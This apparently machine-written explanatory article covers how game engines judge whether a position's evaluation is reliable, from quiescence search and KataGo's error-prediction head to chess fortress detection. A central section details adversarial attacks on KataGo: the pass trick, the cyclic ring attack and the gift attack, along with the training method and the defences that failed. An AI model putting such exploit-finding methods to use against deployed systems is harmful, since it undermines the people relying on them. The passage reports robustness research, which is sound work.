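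In Tavgen's thread *Is it possible to create a good engine without Quiescence?*, H. G. Muller describes a version of Leela that did no search and simply played its network's preferred move. It scored about 50 per cent against Fairy-Max, a much simpler engine. It nearly always gained a large advantage, but in half the games it lost that advantage by missing a tactic. Newer networks are stronger, and Daniel Monroe, who works on Leela's networks, reports that one with 190 million parameters can compete with grandmasters by playing its preferred move without search.

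In the same thread, CRoberson compared versions of a conventional engine, Ares, with and without quiescence search at the same nominal depth. Quiescence search added 686 Elo points at one ply and 347 at eleven. The comparison somewhat favours quiescence search, because that version could examine more positions for each ply of depth, but a deeper main search did not make quiescence search unnecessary.

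Muller proposes reversing the definition, so that a position counts as quiet when the static evaluation scores it accurately. By that definition, a better network makes more positions quiet. The definition also suits games where captures are a poor guide. In Othello every legal move is a capture, and in shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so a capture often makes the position more volatile. The disadvantage is that one can no longer tell whether a position is quiet by looking at the board, without knowing how accurate the network is there.

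Silver and colleagues note that programs with Monte Carlo tree search but no such network were much weaker at chess than alpha-beta engines. But in 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Evidently, shallow traps did not make it lose a game in that match. But the result does not show how often it misses them, and Stockfish was not choosing its moves to exploit that weakness.

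A much deeper problem shows the role of the prior more clearly. Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela and Stockfish 14 a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study with a forced mate 30 plies deep. Stockfish found the mate after 24 minutes. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it and scored the winning first move at −5.6 pawns. Its prior for that move was 7.4 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for a knight capture that took up 92.5 per cent of the search.

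After Maharaj and colleagues played the winning first move, Leela found the mate by searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's original search had covered about 4.4 million positions after that move. If the move had kept getting the same share of the search, Leela would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million positions in total, so a slightly longer search might have found the mate.

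## KataGo: a Go network that predicts its own error

AlphaZero's network gives a score for each position and a probability for each move, but doesn't estimate how reliable the score is. KataGo, an open-source Go program of superhuman strength, has the closest existing thing to a learned quiescence test. Its network also predicts how far its score will be from the results of the program's own searches over the next few turns, and the search gives less weight to scores with a large predicted error.

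In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures stones by surrounding them. A capture search like the one in chess would not help much, because a fight over a group of stones can last dozens of moves before a capture.

In *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go*, Wolf (2011) listed eleven requirements for a good evaluation. The sixth was that it should indicate where its predictions are less accurate, so that the program can search there. His evaluation gave each block of connected stones a probability of surviving, calculated from the neighbouring blocks and points, and repeated the calculation until the probabilities settled. This took fewer than ten rounds in clear-cut positions, but could take hundreds or thousands in very unstable ones, such as those with two touching blocks that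 are each one move from capture.

Wolf suggested measuring instability by the number of rounds the calculation takes to settle. But his evaluation left out the rule of thumb that a group needs two separate enclosed spaces to be safe, and in one professional game it ranked the player's move below every other legal move. Counting rounds would not reliably reveal an error like this, because the calculation can settle without the rule.

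### Averaging scores over playouts

KataGo uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, with an exploration term that favours moves with a high prior and few tries so far. A playout is one line that the program follows to a new position, and a move's score is the average over its playouts.

These averages change slowly. A post in the forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates* describes two moves that score 70 and 65 per cent after a few thousand playouts. The search then finds a reply showing that the first move's true value is 30 per cent. If that move has had 3,000 playouts, it needs about 430 more, all scoring 30 per cent, before its average falls below 65. The program may run out of time before then and play the move anyway. The early scores came from the middle of an unresolved tactic, but an ordinary average counts them as much as the later ones.

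### Training the network to predict its error

KataGo's documentation explains how the program learns which scores to discount. During training, KataGo plays games against itself and records the value v that its search gives the position on each turn. The short-term value target for turn t is a weighted average of that value and the later ones:

target(t) = (1 − λ) × [v(t) + λv(t+1) + λ²v(t+2) + …]

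On a full-size board, λ is about 5/6, so the current search gets a weight of 1/6, the next one 5/36, and so on. The first six searches get about two thirds of the total weight. Smaller boards use a smaller λ because their games are shorter.

One output of the network, called a head, predicts this target. KataGo has had such a head since 2020, along with others that predict about 16 and 50 turns ahead. These heads were originally a training aid, because a search a few turns later gives less noisy feedback than the final result of the game. Version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, was the first to use another head that predicts the squared difference between the short-term prediction and its target.

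Suppose the network predicts a short-term value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search on that turn also gives 0.5. The player then loses a fight, and every later search gives 0.2. The target is 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 5/6 = 0.25, so the squared gap between prediction and target is (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. If the player instead wins the fight in a similar position, later searches might give 0.8, making the target 0.75. The squared gap is again 0.0625, and the error head learns to predict about that much for both positions. These two errors would cancel in Stockfish's correction history, which keeps the sign of each error.

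Training also needs a stop-gradient, which holds the value prediction fixed when the error head is adjusted. Suppose the head predicts a squared gap of 0.09 and the actual one is 0.01. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the mismatch by making the value prediction worse, until it was 0.3 away from the target. KataGo also uses a Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme cases, and trains a similar error head for the predicted margin in points.

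KataGo's developer looked at the predicted errors by hand and found that they behave almost exactly as one would hope. They are low in calm positions, including many openings, where several moves are about equally good. They rise sharply when a fight breaks out and fall again once it is resolved. This is an informal observation, without a measurement of how closely the predicted errors match the actual ones. Users can look at the numbers for themselves, since version 1.12.0 added them to the program's analysis output, according to the release notes in KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!*

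*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a chess network that also has an error head. The head is trained on the same kind of squared difference, but the difference is measured against a reward recorded from self-play.

### Giving uncertain playouts less weight

KataGo weights each playout roughly in inverse proportion to its predicted error. Here is an example with three playouts:

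| Value | Predicted error | Weight (1 ÷ error) | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.43 playouts |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.29 playouts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.29 playouts |

The ordinary average is 0.60, and the weighted average is 12 ÷ 23.3, or about 0.51. KataGo also adds a small constant to every predicted error so that a single playout with a predicted error near zero can't dominate the average. With a constant of 0.1, the weighted average here would be 0.54.

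The weighting reduces the influence of the 0.9 without determining whether it is too high. If 0.9 is correct and the other two scores are wrong, the weighted average is worse than the ordinary one. The method helps only if scores with large predicted errors tend to be less accurate.

KataGo uses the same weights in its exploration formula, where their sum replaces the number of playouts. Ten playouts weighted 0.43 each add up to 4.3. The exploration term divides by one plus this sum, so the divisor is 5.3 instead of 11 and the term is about twice as large. The search therefore tends to return to uncertain lines sooner. This is a gradual form of search extension, with no threshold between quiet and unquiet positions.

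Searching more in uncertain places makes sense in Go because the program has the exact rules. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) deals with programs whose model of the game is wrong, and its method steers the search away from places where the model is uncertain. In tests on simplified Atari games, this recovered at least some of the performance that ordinary search lost. The improvement depended strongly on how precise the learned uncertainty estimate was.

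Version 1.9.0 also began to adjust how much the search explores, based on how much the playout values vary. If all the differences in value between moves doubled, the exploration term would also have to double to keep the search the same. KataGo tracks the variance of the playout values at each position and multiplies the exploration term by roughly its square root. Playout values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are spread 20 times as widely as values of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, so the exploration term could be up to 20 times as large. The actual ratio is smaller because KataGo mixes in a prior estimate of the variance when it has few playouts.

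This variance measures volatility directly, but it is available only after the search has run some playouts from a position. The error head gives its estimate as soon as the network scores the position.

With both changes, version 1.9.0 was about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release using the same network, an expected score of about 61 per cent. About 25 of those points could have come from choosing a better fixed exploration constant, leaving a gain of about 50. KataGo's release notes suggest that perhaps half of the total would carry over to older or smaller networks, though nobody had tested this. The published figures do not separate the two changes, so it is unknown how much the error head contributed alone.

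A later method, the optimistic policy, also uses the error head. This policy is an extra set of move probabilities, trained mainly on positions where the player to move did surprisingly well over the next few turns. KataGo measures the surprise by subtracting the prediction from the target and dividing by the square root of the predicted squared error. If the prediction was 0.5, the target was 0.7 and the predicted squared error was 0.01, the surprise is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, which gives the position a training weight of at least 0.82. If the target had been 0.5, the surprise would be 0 and would contribute only about 0.01 to the weight.

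Using these probabilities in the search added 40 to 90 Elo points. The developer isn't sure why, but suggests that the probabilities lead the search to check more of the moves that might reveal a hidden tactic. If so, they partly serve the same purpose as choosing forcing moves in a chess engine's quiescence search.

KataGo uses its predicted errors only to guide its own search and never defers to another player. Rajamäe (2026), in *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, extended an AlphaZero-style agent to ask an expert for demonstrations during self-play. The agent decides when to ask by measuring its uncertainty as volatility, the variance of the values its search returns for the chosen move.

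### Correcting errors that recur during a search

The error head predicts the size of an error but not its direction. KataGo has a separate method, subtree value bias correction, for errors that are repeatedly in the same direction. Its developer found the method in late 2020. Like Stockfish's correction history, it compares the network's scores with the results of deeper search and adjusts the scores of similar positions.

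The same local tactic may come up in thousands of places in a search tree. If the network overrates it, the search has to find the error separately in each place. KataGo therefore groups positions by the locations of the last two moves, the player who moved last, and the pattern of stones in the 5 × 5 area around the last move. The grouping also depends on which of those stones are one move from capture and which move, if any, the rule against immediate recapture forbids.

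For each position, the program calculates the error as the network's score minus the average value of the positions below it in the tree. It then averages these errors over the group, weighting each by the number of playouts below that position, raised to the power 0.8. It subtracts 0.35 times this average from the network's score for every position in the group.

Suppose a group contains two positions. The network overrated one by 0.20, based on 32 playouts, and underrated the other by 0.14, based on one playout. The first error has a weight of 16, which is 32 to the power 0.8, and the second has a weight of 1. The weighted average error is therefore (16 × 0.20 − 0.14) ÷ 17 = 0.18, and the correction is about 0.06. If the pattern comes up again and the network gives a score of 0.70, the search uses 0.64.

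The method added 30 to 60 Elo points. Older Go programs shared the values themselves between similar positions, but those values also depend on the rest of the board. KataGo's developer suggests that sharing only the errors works better because the network still evaluates the rest of the board. The correction can remove only errors that the search has already found somewhere in the tree.

### The target is a later search, not the truth

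The error head has a similar limit. Its target comes from KataGo's own searches a few turns later, so it learns to predict how much the program's evaluation will change. If the later searches repeat a mistake in the original evaluation, the evaluation changes little and the head learns to predict a low error. It can therefore miss stable errors, which are the most important ones for a quiescence test to catch.

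KataGo's documentation shows how this could happen. In one position, an older network gave the correct move a prior of 0.008 per cent. With an exploration constant of 1, the exploration term for an untried move with that prior takes about 1.6 million playouts to reach 0.1. If the searches on the following turns also miss the move, the target does not show that the score was wrong.

During self-play, KataGo adds random noise to the priors so that it sometimes tries such moves. In the forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, its developer lightvector also asked users to send opening sequences that the program misjudged, so that training games could start from them. These games can fix an error once someone has found it.

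Another option is to compare the score with the final result of the game. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, define the regret of a position as the average squared difference between the search values from that point on and the result. They trained a network to find high-regret positions and started half of the self-play games from a stored set of these positions.

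Tsai and colleagues got better results by training the network to rank positions by regret than by training it to predict the regret directly. Most positions have almost no regret, and the regret of the others usually falls once the agent has practised them. Ranking was enough because they only needed to know which positions had the most regret. It could also be enough for a learned quiescence test that only has to decide which states get more computation.

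They continued training a strong 9 × 9 Go network that had been winning 69.3 per cent of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. Their method raised this to 78.2 per cent, while the same amount of ordinary training raised it to 70.2 per cent. In their main 9 × 9 experiment, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 on entering the store to 0.296 on leaving it. Part of that fall would probably have happened without any learning, because positions selected for one unusually bad result tend to give better results the next time.

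*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measures uncertainty by how often the result changes when the agent plays on from the same position again. It calls this the label change rate, because the result is the label that the value network learns from. If one side wins 90 per cent of games from a position, two independent games from there will have different winners 18 per cent of the time. For an even position, the figure is 50 per cent.

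Cheng and colleagues start with an estimate of the rate and update it by Bayesian inference from the changes they observe, because replaying every position many times would take too much computation. The estimates matched the observed rates with a typical error of 0.02. Training games then branch at positions with a high rate, where the agent plays moves that its search had ranked just below the best. The researchers chose these runners-up because, when a deeper search changed the best move, the new one was among the top three runners-up 79 per cent of the time.

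The agent combines the branches' results into a less noisy training label. Cheng and colleagues found that 10 variations per game worked best. Sample efficiency, or how much the agent learns from a given amount of self-play, improved by 58.5 per cent early in training on 9 × 9 Go and by 47.3 per cent late in training on the full board.

Both methods also flag positions that the network scores correctly. If the network scores an even position as even, the result will still differ from the score, and the label change rate will be at its maximum. KataGo's short-term target avoids this problem because the gap stays near zero as long as later searches also score the position as even. But final results can reveal an error that lasts more than a few turns, if one of the players eventually exploits it.

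In self-play, though, both players have the same weaknesses, so the results can show who wins when both sides play badly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style agent's play with exact solutions for Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The first player can always force a win. On a 10 × 11 grid, the agent chose a winning move only 47.4 per cent of the time when one existed, and its first move was a mistake in all 60 test games.

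When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves to the training, the agent made no mistakes in another 60 games, but it still chose correctly in only 82.9 per cent of positions reached by random play. Their agent was much weaker at Chomp than KataGo is at Go, so these rates are weak evidence of how often KataGo is wrong. No exact solver exists for Go on a full-size board. The cyclic attack, which exposed a serious error in KataGo's evaluation, came from an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo.

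## The Go attack that KataGo did not see coming

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a Go program solely to beat KataGo. Beginners can beat this program, yet it won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting much stronger than the best human players. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones. These games are direct evidence against premise 2, that an estimate becomes volatile when it is unreliable.

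### How the researchers trained the attacker

Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than through self-play, and used only the adversary's moves as training data. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access the network's weights.

The adversary uses the same kind of tree search as KataGo, with one change. An ordinary search picks the opponent's moves the same way it picks the program's own. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. It can therefore find plans that work only because KataGo responds to them badly.

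The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version. Later they increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move (a visit is roughly one playout). Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

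The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and human players then agree on which stranded stones to remove before counting the score. Under the computer rules used in these games, stranded stones stay on the board unless the groups around them are provably safe, and territory containing stones that stay does not count. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too.

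The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo with no search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, and predicted a win by 135 points on average. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. Searching with only 32 visits per move was enough to stop KataGo from falling for the trick, and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues added that rule to KataGo and trained a second adversary, which found the cyclic attack.

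### Capturing a ring of stones

A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to one of its stones. In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it by filling its remaining liberties.

An expert player on the team analysed one of these games. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began its small group, and from move 74 it slowly built the outer wall. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost.

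David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel around and count the same liberties again, so the network rates the group as very safe whether or not it is. Rings are rare in normal play, so the network had few examples from which to learn to correct this error.

The adversary is not a strong player in any other sense. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In a month on a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Against KataGo, its results depended on how much KataGo searched:

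| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the rule against early passing. The adversary did slightly better without that rule, winning 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the decline from the first row to the last is clear.

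### When a volatility alarm would have gone off

Wang and colleagues recorded both programs' estimates on every turn. They also scored KataGo's forecasts with a standard penalty that grows with confidence in the wrong result. In games that the adversary won, the average penalty stayed high for most of the game and fell close to its normal self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Many moves can follow the decisive mistake, and in the game above, play continued for another 109.

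An alarm could be set to go off whenever KataGo's estimate changes by more than 10 percentage points from one turn to the next. In a typical game, it would stay silent while the adversary prepared the trap and go off one move before the capture, too late for KataGo to save the ring. In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost with a modest amount of search, its last chance to win came 6.4 moves before the capture on average, about five moves before the alarm would go off.

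In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. Wang and colleagues show a randomly chosen game in which it jumped up and down between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight (repeated recaptures at the same spot). The alarm would have gone off several times during those moves, but this would have helped only if KataGo could still have saved the ring. Ordinary fights also make the estimate swing, so the alarm would not have identified the ring as the problem.

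KataGo's error head, which predicts how much its score will differ from its search results over the next few turns, might have given an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether KataGo used it in their games. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), lists KataGo's uncertainty weighting as switched on, so the attack apparently works even when the error head guides the search. Neither team's main results include the head's output on positions with a ring, so these experiments do not show whether the predicted error rose or stayed low. Both teams published game records, so this would be easy to check in KataGo's analysis output.

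The head's training target does show what it could have learned from such games. Suppose KataGo's estimate stays at 0.99, then drops to 0.01 and stays there. Twenty turns before the drop, the values after the drop have a combined weight of only (5/6)²⁰, or about 0.03, so the target is 0.96 and the squared gap between estimate and target is only 0.0007. Five turns before the drop, the target is 0.60 and the squared gap is 0.16.

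A head trained on many games like this could therefore warn around the time of KataGo's last chance to save the ring, though not while the adversary is building the trap. But it would need those games in its training data, and rings were rare in KataGo's self-play.

### Why more search helped only partly

A program that searches more might do better against the adversary simply because it builds fewer rings. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions. Their expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with larger budgets:

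| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Extension works on these positions, but they came from an earlier adversary that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, two moves earlier than in the games with less search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

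This happens because the search uses the same network to score the positions where it stops. A line of play that stops before the capture ends with the ring still on the board, and the network overrates that position too. Averaging many such scores does not help, because the errors all go in the same direction. KataGo's correction for recurring errors cannot help either until some line reaches the capture.

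In these experiments, KataGo also searched every position more deeply, whether or not anything seemed wrong. The estimate stayed steady at 99 per cent, so a quiescence test would have given no reason to extend the search in the positions that needed it.

### What the network's activations contain

Wang and colleagues also tested the network on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. They chose the stones so that the change did not affect which groups were alive, who was ahead or which move was best. In two of these pairs, many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different scores, although accurate scores would have been almost the same.

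Here, the score's volatility under a small change of input reveals the error well before the capture. But the test depended on an expert who already knew which stone to change. Changing a stone at random often changes who is really winning, so an automatic version would also flag many positions that KataGo scores correctly.

The network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the position with an intact ring and the one with a broken ring. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe from capture, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions.

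The same channels changed in later versions of KataGo, which trained on positions with rings. This suggests that the channels are involved in the misjudgement, though Wang and colleagues caution that the root cause may lie in earlier layers.

The network therefore contains a signal that distinguishes rings from similar shapes, but its output doesn't show that a ring makes the score less reliable. A separate detector might read the signal directly, but building one would require first knowing that rings are a problem and collecting examples. The evidence so far comes from only a handful of positions.

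### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings that he had picked by hand from the adversary's games. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system practises on inputs that have fooled it. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the newest network playing without search.

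Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000, and it still won by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues later attacked a KataGo network from December 2023 that had undergone a year of adversarial training. A new cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, using what the researchers called the gift attack, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids.

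In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Training it, including the earlier adversary it started from, took about 9 per cent of the computation used to train the May 2024 network.

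They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, the final network usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, beat it in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

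The defence also weakened the network's play: the original KataGo network won 66 per cent of its games against the final one at 4,096 visits each. Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the network could be trained against.

The second defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but it also lost to a cyclic adversary.

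This is how the defended networks did at 65,536 visits per move:

| Network | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the transformer had much less training than its attacker. But the transformer also lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. An opponent that weak should practically never win, so the transformer appears to have the same vulnerability even though it has no convolutional layers.

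Human players see all these rings as versions of the same trick, and anyone who can defend against one can defend against the others. The networks learned to handle the shapes they had trained on but did not reliably handle new ones.

These results stop at May 2024, when KataGo's developer began to release larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not test those networks, so the win rates may not apply to them. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) also describes an optional feature from October 2025 that stores evaluations while a user explores a position. If the user plays out a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is much more likely to find the move from the earlier position. This can correct a stable error, but only after the user has played out the line.

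### An alarm can share the score's blind spot

KataGo's score and its predicted error come from the same network, trained on the same self-play games. If those games contain few rings, the network gets little training on them for either output. Self-play can also make this gap worse. According to KataGo's documentation, if the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, the training data fill up with games that avoid it, and the network's probability for the move can fall almost to zero. KataGo then plays even fewer games that could reveal the mistake.

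The adversary's network, which was trained on different data, estimated the outcome much more accurately than KataGo's. In the sample of games with the passing trick, it put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 per cent on average, and the adversary won 98.8 per cent of the games. KataGo's network estimated that KataGo was almost certain to win. An alarm that compared the two estimates would have detected the error before KataGo passed. But the adversary had learned from games in which KataGo made this mistake, so the comparison would be much less useful against an attack that nobody had discovered yet.

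Checking KataGo's value estimate against another strong program's may not be enough. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are superhuman Go programs that learned from their own self-play games, not KataGo's. The cyclic adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either. The expert on Wang's team learned the attack from the game records and used it by hand to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. If KataGo deferred to Leela Zero in a position with a ring, it might well get the same wrong answer.

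A human amateur would judge these positions better than the network, despite being much weaker at Go overall. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if an all-knowing observer could never find a moment when handing the decision to a person of ordinary skill would reliably give a much better result. None of the networks they tested meets this standard. In practice there is no such observer, so a volatility alarm would have to trigger the handover.

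How much this weakens premise 2 depends on who chooses the positions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. An alarm tested only on ordinary games could have performed very well over those years, but the adversary then produced the same rare error in almost every game.

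## Chess fortresses: a wrong score that does not move

A chess fortress is a position in which one side is far ahead in material but cannot break through, so the game is a draw if the defender plays correctly. The score for such a position can stay wrong until the players agree to a draw, whereas KataGo's estimate in the cyclic attack collapsed shortly before the capture.

Tsvetkov, in *Endgame fortress handling*, a thread on a programmers' forum, gives an example that is easy to check by hand. Capital letters are White's pieces:

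```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . k . . . .
6  p . p . p . p .
5  P p P p P p P p
4  . P . P . P . P
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . Q . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Every pawn has an enemy pawn directly in front of it, and none can capture anything. The fifth row is full, so White's king and queen cannot get past it. The queen can attack the black pawns on that row, but another black pawn defends each one. Black only has to move the king around near the middle of the back two rows.

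A program that counts material scores this position at +9 for White. Quiescence search does not change the score, because White has no captures or checks. A one-ply search and a 30-ply search both return +9, since White can always keep the queen and Black has nothing to take. Almost every white move leads to the same score, so the position also counts as stable by Beal's measure.

The search could find the draw through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. That would require looking 100 plies ahead.

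### Treating a flat score as a warning

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposed a test that, unlike a volatility alarm, treats an unchanging score as a warning sign. If a position is really won, a deeper search should find more progress towards the win, such as extra material, and the score should rise. A large advantage that stays the same at every depth suggests there is no progress to find.

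The test takes an engine's scores for its best few moves at a series of search depths. The warning signs are that the scores stop changing beyond a certain depth and that several moves have nearly the same score. In one simple fortress, the five best moves had practically identical scores from 9 plies onwards. Collecting the main scores takes almost no extra computation, because engines already search to one depth after another.

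Their main example comes from a game played in 1970. Black let White's knight take the black queen, recaptured, and then used pawns to close the board. White had a queen against Black's bishop but no way through Black's position. The leading engines of 2012 all took the queen too, although White had a slower plan that wins. In the final position, Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, gave White an advantage of 6.74 to 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

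Guid and Bratko then tested 12 fortresses from an endgame manual by Mark Dvoretsky, using Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini 1.5a, at the same depths. In all 12, both engines' scores barely changed beyond some depth. Houdini's varied slightly, but much less than one would expect in a won position.

This shows that the test can detect fortresses, but every position in the set was a fortress, so the experiment did not measure how often the test gives false alarms. Guid and Bratko call the method semi-automatic. The engine supplies the scores, but a person has to judge whether a score is flat because the paper does not define "practically the same" numerically.

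The experiment also relied on an expert to identify the fortresses, and experts make mistakes. For more than a century, players believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops with a fortress in a corner. Tablebases, databases of perfect play for endgames with few pieces, later showed that the bishops usually win. Tsvetkov also noticed that a queen could probably get through in one of the positions he had posted as a fortress.

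### Do the scores of won positions really rise?

Guid (2010) gives the theory behind the test in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*. He argues that deeper search moves scores towards the values at the end of the game, and not, as researchers usually assume, towards some ideal score for the position. Scores should therefore keep rising in a won position and falling in a lost one.

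Guid and Bratko (2017), in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation*, found this tendency in a large set of positions from real games. Scores from different depths are therefore not directly comparable. In a won position, if an engine searches one move to 12 plies and an equally good move to 10, the first may score higher only because it was searched more deeply. Guid and Bratko also repeated the fortress test with Stockfish 8 on a larger set of positions that included the original 12.

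Scores in winning positions tend to rise with search depth, but they don't always. A 2019 version of Stockfish analysed the starting position with Black's queen removed, which is almost certainly a win for White. It put White's advantage at 13.30 pawns at depth 1 and 13.44 at depth 44, so the flat-score test would wrongly flag the position as a possible fortress. With so many pieces still undeveloped, even a deep search may not reach the exchanges that would increase White's lead.

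An older case from Guid and Bratko shows that a flat score can be a problem even when the position is won. A 2006 version of Rybka, searching 4 or more plies, gave the same score of 4.92 to every winning position with a king and rook against a king, unless it found a checkmate. The scores therefore did not show which moves brought the win closer. With a 10-ply search, Rybka failed to win 19 of 100 games from positions where perfect play gives mate in 16 moves. With a 2-ply search, its scores increased during play, and it won every game in a test from random positions.

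### Looking for a way through

A program that uses the test to avoid fortresses has to apply it before committing to a line of play, because the warning comes too late once the fortress is complete. In the 1970 game, it would need to examine the position after the queen capture, detect that the large advantage had stopped growing, and look for another plan.

A flat score can also mean that a win exists but the search has not found it. Guid and Bratko give a position in which White seems unable to make progress but can win by giving up two of its last three pawns. At its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made Rybka calculate exact scores for all moves, instead of cutting off those that looked inferior, it ranked the sacrifice first at 17 plies.

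An earlier sign appeared between 2 and 10 plies, where the score for the sacrifice was rising but still well below the flat scores of the other moves. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend that when the best line's score stays flat, the engine should score every legal move to a moderate depth and look more closely at any whose score is rising. In this position, scoring all the moves to 12 plies took less than 10 seconds on a 1.83 GHz computer.

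This is a form of extension, but the engine applies it when the score stays the same. It also changes how the engine chooses what to examine, since a low score that is rising can deserve more attention than a high score that is not.

### How engines handle fortresses

Tsvetkov proposed a fully automatic rule for endgames. The engine would declare a draw if all of these conditions held:

1. The pieces other than pawns add up to less than a quarter of their total value at the start of the game.
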